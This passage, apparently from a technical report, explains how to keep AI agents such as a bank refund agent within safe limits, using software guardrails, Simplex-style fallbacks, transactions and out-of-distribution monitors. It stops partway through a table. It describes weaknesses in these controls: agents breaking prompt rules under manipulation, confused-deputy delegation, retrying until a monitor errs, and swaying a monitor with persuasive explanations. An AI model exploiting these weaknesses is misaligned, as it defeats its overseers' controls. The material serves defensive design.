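The agent must hand over both of the following requests. In the first, a customer reports a duplicate charge of $900. The agent pays nothing, puts the case on hold and sends it to the card-disputes team with the records of both transactions. In the second, a customer asks for a refund of a $40 charge that she doesn't recognize. The amount is within the limit, but somebody may have stolen her card details, so the agent sends the case to the fraud team, which, unlike the agent, can block the card. If the case waited in the disputes queue over a weekend, a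 thief could keep spending, so the bank needs a fraud team on duty around the clock.

### Rules in software and rules in a prompt

The bank can catch the $900 request with a line of code in the payment tool that rejects the payment whatever the model outputs. Catching the $40 request requires interpreting the customer's message. Developers usually handle this with a rule in the system prompt, the instructions they give a model before the conversation starts. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), for example, only the system prompt defines the test agents' scope and fallback reply.

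Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many rules can be enforced by checks in software, which they call "symbolic guardrails". They first reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. In 61% of them the agent received no safety or security rules, and in another 24% it received only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five benchmarks stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five involved agents with a fixed range of tasks.

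Hong and colleagues then reviewed the rules for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's before canceling it. The medical benchmark had no rules of its own, so the team had language models write them, and code could enforce only 34 of those 57. The proportion might be different for a bank's agent.

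When the rules were only in the prompt, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of the airline tasks, 21% of the car tasks and 23% of the medical tasks. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, the figure rose to 62%. The older GPT-4o broke rules in 52% of the airline tasks. Newer models may do better, but a prompt can't guarantee that a model will follow the rules.

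With the checks on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the team used the same checks to detect violations and to block them. The more informative result is that the checks didn't stop the agents from completing tasks. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 59% to 72% in the car and from 59% to 67% with medical records, while the gains on the airline tasks were too small to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and finds a permitted way to finish the task.

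Code can't enforce rules about tone or made-up information, or rules whose wording needs interpretation. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that developers could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that version, but it will deny compensation to customers who ask in other words.

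The refund agent could use a similar substitute. The payment tool might pay a duplicate-charge claim only if it finds two matching charges in the account. Then the $40 request can't lead to a payment, even if the agent mistakes it for a duplicate charge. But the check doesn't send the customer to the fraud team. That handover still depends on how the model interprets her message, and it is harder to enforce in software than a block on the payment.

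Fixed checks also work only if the agent has a fixed job. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a personal assistant that can send money. A payment is correct if the user asked for a refund to a friend, but theft if the user only asked for a summary of the inbox. In the paper's system, a separate model writes a policy for each request, and software checks every tool call against it. The model sees only the user's prompt and the descriptions of the tools, so malicious emails or web pages can't influence the policy. If the user asks to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount on that list.

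Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks. But this method could not replace the bank's own limits, because the user's request determines what the policy allows. If a customer demanded $900, the policy would allow a payment of $900.

### Domains for several agents

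A bank might divide the refund work among several agents. Hsu and colleagues say the domain of such a system includes the union of the agents' domains, plus the channel between them, with its messages, delegated tasks and credentials. The union is useful for deciding what to test, but it is too wide to describe what the system can be relied on to do. For example, the agent that reads messages might handle personal and business accounts, while the agent that pays refunds handles only personal accounts. Business accounts are then in the union, but the system can't complete a business refund.

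Actions combine less obviously. Suppose one agent may read accounts and write case notes (A1 and A5), and another may read those notes and mark a case as approved (A1 and A6). Every night, an ordinary payment program pays all the approved cases. The agents' combined permissions, {A1, A5, A6}, don't include moving funds (A9), but their joint work moves funds. Checking each agent's permissions would reveal no problem. Hsu and colleagues therefore want the profile of the whole system to record A9 and the points in the chain where a control can stop it. In this example, the $200 limit belongs in the payment program.

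An agent can also get around its limits by asking another agent for help. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this the "confused deputy" problem. An agent without a permission sends a request to one that has it, and the second agent assumes the request is legitimate. Agents built on language models are especially prone to this, because developers don't generally train the models to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at each delegation and checking it again before each sensitive action. For example, the agent that reads a customer's message could pass on permission to refund only one particular charge. They also recommend testing the agents together, over many rounds of interaction, because individually safe agents may not form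 a safe system.

Reid and colleagues warn that a customer may use an AI assistant, which adds to the system an agent that the organization doesn't govern. The refund agent's profile requires only that the customer has logged in, and an assistant with the customer's password would meet that condition. The profile would need another row specifying who or what is sending the messages.

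## Theory of the handover: when switching to a fallback keeps a system safe

A switch to a fallback keeps a system safe only if it happens early enough. A fast-moving car that starts to brake one meter from a wall will crash, even if its monitor was right to raise the alarm. Control engineers have proved that, under certain assumptions, the switch always happens in time, however badly the untrusted component behaves. A software agent meets some of these assumptions more easily than a car does, but it barely meets others.

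### The Simplex architecture

The proof belongs to a design called the Simplex architecture, in which a switch chooses between an untrusted high-performance component and a simple trusted one. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way for factories to upgrade their control software without shutting down. In the demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members added whatever bugs they liked to the new control software. The upgrade could improve the pendulum's control but not make it worse.

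Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and later illustrated it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In the example, engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items, and then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final result is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

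Engineers usually can't check a steering command this way, because they can't tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to accept any command after which the simple controller could still keep the system stable, and reject the rest. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

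Run-time assurance extends this idea beyond flight controls. Aviation has a standard for it, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which presents it as an alternative to establishing a complex function's safety at design time. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the drafting group's reasoning for this edition in their paper *ASTM F3269*. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the assurance level that the untrusted function's job requires. Every operating point also needs a monitor that can detect misbehavior and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, engineers must develop it or forbid operation there.

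The operational design domain therefore depends partly on what the fallback can handle. The rooftop drone's table allows wind of up to 8 meters per second. If its escape routine works only up to 6, the limit must be lowered to 6, even if the detector works perfectly at 8.

### Safe states and recoverable states

Let S be the safe set, which contains every state in which the system has not yet caused harm. For a car approaching a wall, S contains every combination of position and speed in which the car hasn't hit it. But a car that is 30 meters away, and needs 40 to stop, is in S and will still crash. The monitor has to protect a smaller set, the recoverable states:

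R = {x in S : the system stays in S if the fallback takes over at x}

Terminology varies. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call S the "constraint set" and R the "safe set". R depends on the fallback. A fallback that brakes gently needs more room to stop, so fewer states are recoverable and the untrusted component has less freedom.

At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the component's command would lead to. If that state is in R, the system executes the command. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

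Suppose the system starts in R. If the monitor lets the command through, the next state is in R, because the monitor has checked that it will be. If the fallback acts instead, the next state is also in R, because the fallback started from a recoverable state and can carry on from the next one. The system is therefore in R after every step, and since R lies inside S, the system never causes harm. The argument doesn't depend on how the component chose its command, so it applies equally to a neural network, a language model or an unconscious pilot.

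Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Auto GCAS system continually predicts the path of its own recovery maneuver and acts when that path comes too close to the ground. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and saved the aircraft.

A computer can't simulate a recovery forever, but it can simulate the fallback until the system reaches a state in which it can safely remain, such as a car being parked or an airplane circling. For road vehicles, this state is the minimal risk condition.

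### How early the monitor must fire

For the car, the recoverable states follow from school physics. If the car travels at speed v, brakes at a rate a and needs a time t to switch, it must begin the switch at a distance of at least

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², this gives 10 + 40 = 50 meters. With a delay of 2 seconds, it gives 40 + 40 = 80 meters. If the fallback is a person who needs 10 seconds to take over, the monitor must trigger 200 + 40 = 240 meters in advance.

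The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, but the untrusted component is then still in control and may accelerate. If it does so at 3 m/s² for the 2 seconds, the car covers 46 meters, reaches 26 m/s and needs another 68 meters to stop. The monitor would have to fire at about 114 meters instead of 80.

Firing much earlier than necessary is also risky, because users may switch the fallback off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. To avoid false pull-ups, its designers asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They then set the system to act later than an alert pilot would, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes switching logic with the same goal, which gives the untrusted controller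 as much time in control as a mathematical proof of correctness allows.

### What the proof assumes

The proof rests on seven assumptions, and each can fail even in the braking example.

- **The safe set covers the harms that matter.** A rule about the wall doesn't protect a cyclist beside the car.
- **The system starts in a recoverable state.** If the monitor is switched on 30 meters from the wall at 20 m/s, it is already too late.
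- **The monitor knows the current state.** If the car is doing 22 m/s when its sensor reads 20, it needs 59 meters instead of 50.
- **The model predicts correctly what each command will do.** If a wet road halves the braking rate, a car whose monitor fires at 50 meters hits the wall at about 14 m/s.
- **The check and the switch happen in time.** A monitor that runs ten times a second lets the car travel 2 meters between checks.
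- **The component can't bypass or corrupt the safety parts.** If it can send commands straight to the engine, the switch is useless.
- **The fallback works when the system needs it.** Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that physical damage can change how a system responds, so that the original fallback no longer works.

Sha lists the last three as properties for engineers to verify. Timing is easy to neglect. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), existing methods for designing fallback controllers ensure that the system eventually recovers but set no deadline.

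In practice, monitors are sometimes wrong. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, bound the total risk over T decisions:

P(harm) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α₁ is the largest chance that the set of actions permitted at the first decision includes an unsafe one, and the later αs are defined the same way for later decisions. η is the remaining risk that the design-time safety case is wrong, for example about the fallback. If each α is 1 in 100,000, 1,000 decisions contribute up to 1%. The bound holds for any component, even if somebody replaces it halfway through.

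But it requires the monitor to decide the whole set of permitted actions at once. Many monitors judge each proposal separately, so a component that keeps trying can eventually get an unsafe action accepted. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. This matters for language-model agents, which often try again after a refusal. A fixed spending limit avoids the problem because repeating a request doesn't change whether it is allowed.

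### When control may go back

According to the proof, the component may regain control as soon as its next command would lead to a recoverable state. Hobbs and colleagues call this an "unlatched" design. Its weakness is chattering, or rapid switching between the component and the fallback.

Suppose the car's monitor allows for a delay of 0.5 seconds, but the brakes actually respond in 0.1. The car starts to brake 48 meters from the wall, and once it has slowed to 16 m/s it satisfies the rule again. The component takes over, holds the car's speed and triggers the monitor almost immediately. The brakes come on for 0.8 seconds, then 0.64, then 0.51, and so on until the car stops. Chattering like this wears out machinery and interrupts other equipment. It can also undermine the proof, because each switch takes time and may disturb the system in ways the model leaves out.

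A "latched" design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a fixed time or for a person's approval. A sensible release condition requires the system to be back on the safe side of the trigger point by some margin, and evidence that the original problem has ended.

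The returning component also needs current information. Sha and colleagues handled this in software upgrades by first giving the new program live data while ignoring its output. The new program took control only after its output had settled, and the system could switch back automatically if the change failed. Similarly, if staff block a customer's card while handling the case, the refund agent must be told before it resumes the conversation.

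### What each kind of fallback must guarantee

| Fallback | Example | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A car parks on the shoulder | The system can reach the stop from every recoverable state and remain there safely |
| Reduced function | A drone flies on through fog but doesn't land | The remaining functions don't depend on the part that failed |
| Simpler controller | The 777's 747-based control laws | It keeps the system safe for as long as it is in charge |
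| Second model | Another language model answers the customer | It is right where the first model is wrong, or a trusted check can catch its errors |
| Person | A driver takes the wheel | The person understands the situation and acts within the time allowed |

Stopping the system may be drastic. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of cargo drones in which the system terminates the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. This protects people on the ground, but the drone may be lost.

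Fallback controllers differ in how long they must stay in control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and then hand back control, from reversionary controllers, which complete the task. The ground collision avoidance system Auto GCAS only has to pull the aircraft up, whereas a reversionary autopilot would have to fly the rest of the route.

A second model used as the fallback is hard to trust for the same reasons as the first, but it doesn't always have to be trusted. In one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, an untrusted fallback generates escape plans and a trusted monitor simulates each one. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. No comparable proof exists when the fallback is a person, so designers have to measure how quickly and how well people respond.

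### The proof applied to a software agent

Several research groups want to apply the Simplex design to language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the run-time layer for physical systems that contain these models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that fail through faulty reasoning and departures from protocol, and treats how to adapt the design to such failures as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, also separates the untrusted model from an independent check, but states that it does not offer Simplex's formal guarantees.

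The main obstacle is the lack of a model of the environment. Two numbers describe the car, but no equation predicts how a customer will react to a message or what other software will do with a case note. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can even list an agent's possible failures at design time.

For some harms, though, the bank needs only a tiny model. Let r be the total that the refund agent has paid a customer in the past 30 days, and let the safe set be r ≤ $200. A payment of p changes r to r + p. The fallback, putting the case on hold, leaves r unchanged or lets it fall as payments become more than 30 days old, so every safe state is recoverable and the proof works as it does for the car. Timing is easier too, because a payment can wait for the check. The bank must still process payments one at a time. If a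 customer has already received $150, two simultaneous refunds of $40 would each pass the check but together exceed the limit.

This proves that the agent can't overpay, but not that it pays the right person. A thief with the customer's password can send the same message the customer would send. Wan and colleagues prove that when two situations look identical to a monitor but require different decisions, the monitor can't be both safe and useful. If it allows payment to at most 5% of such thieves, it also allows payment to at most 5% of the genuine customers whose requests look the same.

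Checks on meaning are also weaker than checks on amounts. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that enforces the approval procedure for changes that agents propose to cloud systems, but the gate's check on whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

The assumption about bypassing requires that the agent can reach the bank's money only through the payment tool. Wan and colleagues also require that the set of permitted actions not depend on new content from the component. A monitor that reads the agent's explanation of why a payment is justified breaks this condition, because a persuasive explanation could change whether the monitor permits the payment.

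### When there is no simple substitute

Some agents have a trusted fallback like the slow sorting program. *GURU* (2026), a system of agents for engineering and operations, uses validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms as its trusted tier, and a rules engine chooses between them and the learned agents. But nobody has a simple, proven program that can interpret a customer's message.

The fallback doesn't have to do the agent's job if putting a case on hold is enough to prevent harm, as it is when the risk is a wrong payment. But when delay is harmful, as with the unrecognized $40 charge, the fallback must be able to block the card. A second model could suggest blocking it, but the bank has no trusted way to check whether the suspicion is correct.

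The remaining fallback is people, and the bank needs enough of them. If the agent receives 10,000 messages a day and hands over 5% of them, and each takes ten minutes to handle, the bank needs about eleven employees to do the 83 hours of work each day. A wave of fraud could multiply the handovers when a quick response matters most.

### Rollback, staged commits and reversible actions

If the fallback is to stop, a task left half-finished may not be in a recoverable state. For example, if the refund agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, an employee who sees no record may pay the customer again.

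Databases avoid such states with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to agents by releasing the effects of their work only after validation. *Cordon* (2026) states the condition for releasing them, called a commit:

commit only if the work is valid, external effects are still staged, and local changes are recoverable

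An effect, such as a payment, is "staged" when the system has prepared it but not released it. The work is valid if it passes checks against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. The refund agent's payment, case note and reply would all wait as drafts, which the fallback could safely discard before their release. The release can still fail halfway, because payments and messages go through different systems. *Cordon* therefore labels each external effect so that a repeated request need not cause a second payment.

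A system can fully roll back only what it controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which developers can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where they can undo only some actions. When an action can't be undone, the agent needs a compensating action that offsets it. This approach comes from a 1987 database technique called the saga. *POLAR* (2026) compares two agent systems that use versions of it. SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans the work, while STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions for a separate agent to undo. *POLAR* objects that people can audit the rollback in such systems only after it has run.

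Compensation may also fail. The bank can ask for its $200 back, but the customer may have spent it. Few studies address this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

The safest approach is to check before the irreversible step. *MemTX* (2026), a memory system for agents, consults a gate before every irreversible action and lets reversible ones through. In its running example, a refund stays blocked while the agent's belief that the customer is eligible is tentative. The payment is the deadline for the check, like the 50-meter mark. If the bank can cancel payments for two hours, the deadline moves to two hours after payment, but a three-hour review that starts at payment will still finish too late.

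All of this requires the bank to know which actions are irreversible. It can classify the refund agent's four tools once, before deployment. This doesn't work for a general-purpose agent with a web browser, whose only tool may be a mouse click that opens a menu on one page and buys a plane ticket on the next.

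## Theory of detection: what a monitor can and cannot establish

The safety proof for run-time assurance assumes that the monitor can determine the current state. A monitor can measure a drone's height or add up a customer's refunds, but it can only infer whether an image is unlike the training data or whether an answer is wrong. How reliable these inferences are depends on what the monitor checks, how it sets its threshold and how rare domain exits are.

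### Three questions a monitor may answer

A monitor may check whether the situation is outside the written domain, whether the input is unlike the training data, or whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong. The results can disagree, as these invented cases for the rooftop drone's detector show.

| Situation | Inside the written domain? | Like the training data? | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
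| The drone is at 65 meters. The limit is 60, but the training images go up to 70 | No | Yes | Right |
| Solar panels cover the roof, in clear daylight | Yes | No | Right: it reports an empty roof |
| A person in a gray coat lies on a gray roof | Yes | Yes | Wrong: it misses the person |

A check of the written domain flags only the flight at 65 meters, and a check against the training data flags only the solar panels. Neither flags the only dangerous case, the person in the gray coat.

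Training data can extend well beyond the written domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports that about 36% of 12,212 training images of runways were outside the domain for its landing system.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should be judged by the wrong answers it rejects. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

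D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. The scope changes whenever developers retrain the model, even if the training data stay the same.

To test whether out-of-distribution detection is a good substitute for detecting a model's errors, Guérin and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with images from new classes, altered images and images manipulated to fool the model. They knew which images were which, so they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected exactly the out-of-distribution ones. New classes should be the easiest case, since the model's answer is always wrong. Even there, in at least half of the tests, the perfect detector let through more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on ordinary images. Unfamiliar images are usually rarer in service than in these tests, so ordinary images would account for a larger share of the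 errors.

The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced a model's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues add that nobody can say objectively how bright an image must be before it counts as out of distribution.

Developers can measure errors in a test because they know the correct answers. Those answers aren't available in service, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs.

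### Rules, distances and confidence

The simplest method is a rule check, which compares each measured attribute with its written limits. A monitor generated from the drone's table would work this way. Engineers can verify such rules, but the rules often need information that isn't in the model's input, such as the drone's height.

Software can also learn limits from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* describes a monitor that measures four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges. It learns how these properties vary in the training images and flags any image with an extreme value. Each additional check increases false alarms. If four independent checks each flag 1% of ordinary images, together they flag 3.9%.

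These properties say little about what an image shows, so other methods use the model's internal features, the numbers that a network computes from an input before it produces an answer. A distance-based monitor works in four steps:

1. It runs the training images through the network and stores their features.
2. It computes the features of each new image.
3. It measures how far they are from the stored ones, for example from the tenth-nearest.
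4. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A common alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, compares the new features e(x) with the average features μ_c of each class c:

d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes, of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2, another has 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. A difference of 2 in the first feature then adds 1 to the score, while the same difference in the second adds 16. Density methods similarly estimate how common an input's feature values were in training and flag the input if they were rare.

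These methods fail when the network has not learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because the network had not been trained to tell them apart. A dog was scored as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Larger models learn more features, but on a hard set of images even the largest model they tested had not learned enough to separate all the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones.

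A confidence threshold uses the model's output instead. A classifier gives each class k a score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the bank uses a classifier to sort messages into duplicate charges, overdraft fees and questions about an existing case. One message gets scores of 4, 1 and 0, which give the first class a probability of 94%. Another gets 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, which give that class only 40%. With a threshold of 80%, the monitor accepts the first message and hands the second over to the fallback.

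But the probabilities always add up to 100% across the listed classes. A complaint that a mortgage broker charged a fee twice might also get 94% for "duplicate charge", since it resembles the other two classes even less. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a combined score, calls this a blind spot of all methods that use only output scores. Li and colleagues measured it on 14 image models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the monitors also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images.

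They found a similar result for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, monitors accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. But one of those datasets uses the same three labels as the model, so the model may answer many of its examples correctly. Accepting the examples it answers correctly would be a failure of out-of-distribution detection but not of safety.

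One remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier recognized bottles and cans as outsiders, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. For the refund agent, examples of mortgage complaints would help only with similar requests.

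### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s, adds one to any existing model. The model gives a list of possible answers, and the list contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) sets out the procedure, which the bank could apply to its classifier as follows:

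1. Collect 99 messages, with their correct classes, that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Give each message the score s = 1 − (the probability of its correct class).
3. Sort the scores and call the 90th smallest q.
4. For a new message, list every class whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. The agent could proceed when the list contains exactly one class and hand over otherwise. In general, for n messages and an accepted error rate α, q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

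P(the correct class is in the list) ≥ 1 − α

If the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though the lists will then be long.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the probability of the data doesn't depend on their order. This is weaker than requiring independent messages, but a change in the messages after calibration can break it. If the bank introduces a new fee, customers will write about things that the 99 messages never mentioned. A domain exit usually breaks the assumption too, and a mortgage complaint has no correct class on the list. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the cases where the bank most needs a monitor.

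The same ranking can still limit false alarms. Suppose a monitor gives each message a distance score and flags a new message only if it ranks among the five highest of the 100. An ordinary message from inside the domain then has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. This limit holds whatever messages from outside the domain look like, but it doesn't limit how many of those the monitor misses.

The guarantee is also an average, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasizes. If 90% of messages are about duplicate charges, the lists could be right for 95% of those and only 45% of the rest, and still be right 90% of the time overall. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee the rate for every individual input only by listing every possible answer.

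The guarantee also does not apply separately to the messages the agent acts on. If half the lists contain two classes and always include the correct one, the single-class lists could be right only 80% of the time. The bank needs a different method to control errors among those messages.

### When to answer and when to hand over

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. It should do so when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. If p is the probability that the answer is right, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a handover, the rule is:

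hand over if (1 − p) × L > c

For example, if a wrong refund costs the bank $50 and a handover costs $5, the agent should hand over whenever p is below 90%.

The rule needs the true value of p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that the rule performs poorly when estimates of p are far off. If the agent estimates 95% but the true figure is 80%, it will answer at an expected cost of $10 when a handover would have cost $5.

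Costs are often hard to state, so developers may instead set a limit on errors or on handovers. They then use two measures:

coverage = answered requests / all requests

selective risk = wrong answers / answered requests

A higher confidence threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk. Developers can maximize coverage for a given risk, or minimize risk for a given coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy in both cases has the same form as Chow's rule, under which the classifier answers when the expected loss is below a threshold and declines when it is above. For the bank, the number of staff may determine the threshold. If they can handle only 5% of messages, coverage has to be at least 95%.

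The result depends heavily on the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared scores for the language model Qwen-7B on science questions. When the score was the average likelihood of the model's answer, the model got 37% of the answered questions wrong at 80% coverage. When the model instead judged whether its own answer was correct, the error rate fell to 27%, and the coverage it could reach with 10% errors rose from 1% to 46%. On another benchmark, TruthfulQA, the gain was much smaller, and a different likelihood score did better than self-judgment. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that such comparisons need equal coverage, because a model can look more accurate just by declining more questions.

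With a perfect confidence score, an agent that is right on 90% of messages could answer exactly those 90% and make no errors. Actual scores rank some wrong answers above right ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that recalibration cannot close the gap between actual and perfect scores if it preserves the ranking. Correcting a confidence of 95% to 80% in this way makes Chow's rule more accurate, but the agent will still make the same errors at any given coverage.

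*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to limit the error rate among the requests a model answers. Developers measure the error rate at each abstention threshold on held-back examples and add a margin for chance. They then choose the threshold that lets the model answer the most requests while keeping that total within the target. Because of the margin, the method can need a lot of data, for the same reason that random tests can't easily demonstrate a very low failure rate. As with conformal prediction, the limit holds only while new requests resemble the held-back ones.

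Chow's rule gives every handover the same cost, but the person who takes over can also be wrong. Learning to defer takes this into account. Developers train a model to decide who should handle each case, using past cases that record the correct answer and what the person decided. In the bank's case, the rule becomes:

hand over if (chance the agent is wrong) × $50 > (chance the employee is wrong) × $50 + $5

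Suppose a faded receipt gives the agent a 20% chance of error and an employee a 30% chance. Chow's rule would hand the case over, because the agent's expected cost of $10 exceeds the $5 charge for a handover. Learning to defer would leave the case with the agent, because it also counts the employee's expected errors, which bring the cost of a handover to $20. If the employee's chance of error were 1%, a handover would cost $5.50 and be the better choice.

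The method needs records of employees' decisions on the same kinds of cases. It may choose badly if the employees become less careful under a heavier workload, or if a request is unlike any in the records.

### What a monitor can learn from examples inside the domain

Most out-of-distribution detectors learn only from ordinary examples, because nobody can collect every kind of unusual example. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this can work. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough ordinary examples, gets close to the lowest achievable error for every combination of ordinary and unusual data under consideration.

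There is a proof that, apart from trivial cases, no algorithm can learn to detect unusual inputs from ordinary examples alone if every combination of ordinary and unusual inputs is possible, because the two kinds can overlap. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on some scale, and unusual ones from 8 to 18. An input of 9 could be either, and the best guess depends on which kind is more common. The ordinary examples don't show how common unusual inputs are, or even that they start at 8.

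Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two kinds of input don't overlap. For standard neural networks, it is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but probably far too many for this to help in practice. A later version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the impossibility results to detectors judged only by how well they rank inputs, so choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem.

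Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, such as a gap between ordinary and unusual inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a simple algorithm for this case. If every unusual input is more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one, the monitor can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unusual input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

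However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. If each feature is divided into ten bands and a monitor needs one example for every combination of bands, three features require 1,000 examples and twenty require 10²⁰. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is possible without a gap if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the density of either kind varies smoothly enough, within limits known in advance. They disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that would have made detection learnable under broader conditions.

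These worst-case results don't show that a particular monitor will fail on the inputs it receives, and Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms. The results also don't apply to a written rule, because its author supplies information about what lies outside the domain. For example, the drone's monitor can flag a flight above 60 meters without needing examples of such flights.

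The refund agent needs a learned monitor mainly for requests that no simple rule can identify. A request for a poem is far from anything in the agent's domain, but a report of an unrecognized $40 charge may share most of its words with a report of a duplicate $40 charge. The theory therefore offers less assurance that a monitor can learn to tell the two reports apart. Fang and colleagues describe detection in such near cases as an open question.

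### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if domain exits are rare. Suppose the refund agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are out of scope. Its monitor detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which makes 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Out of scope | In scope | Total |
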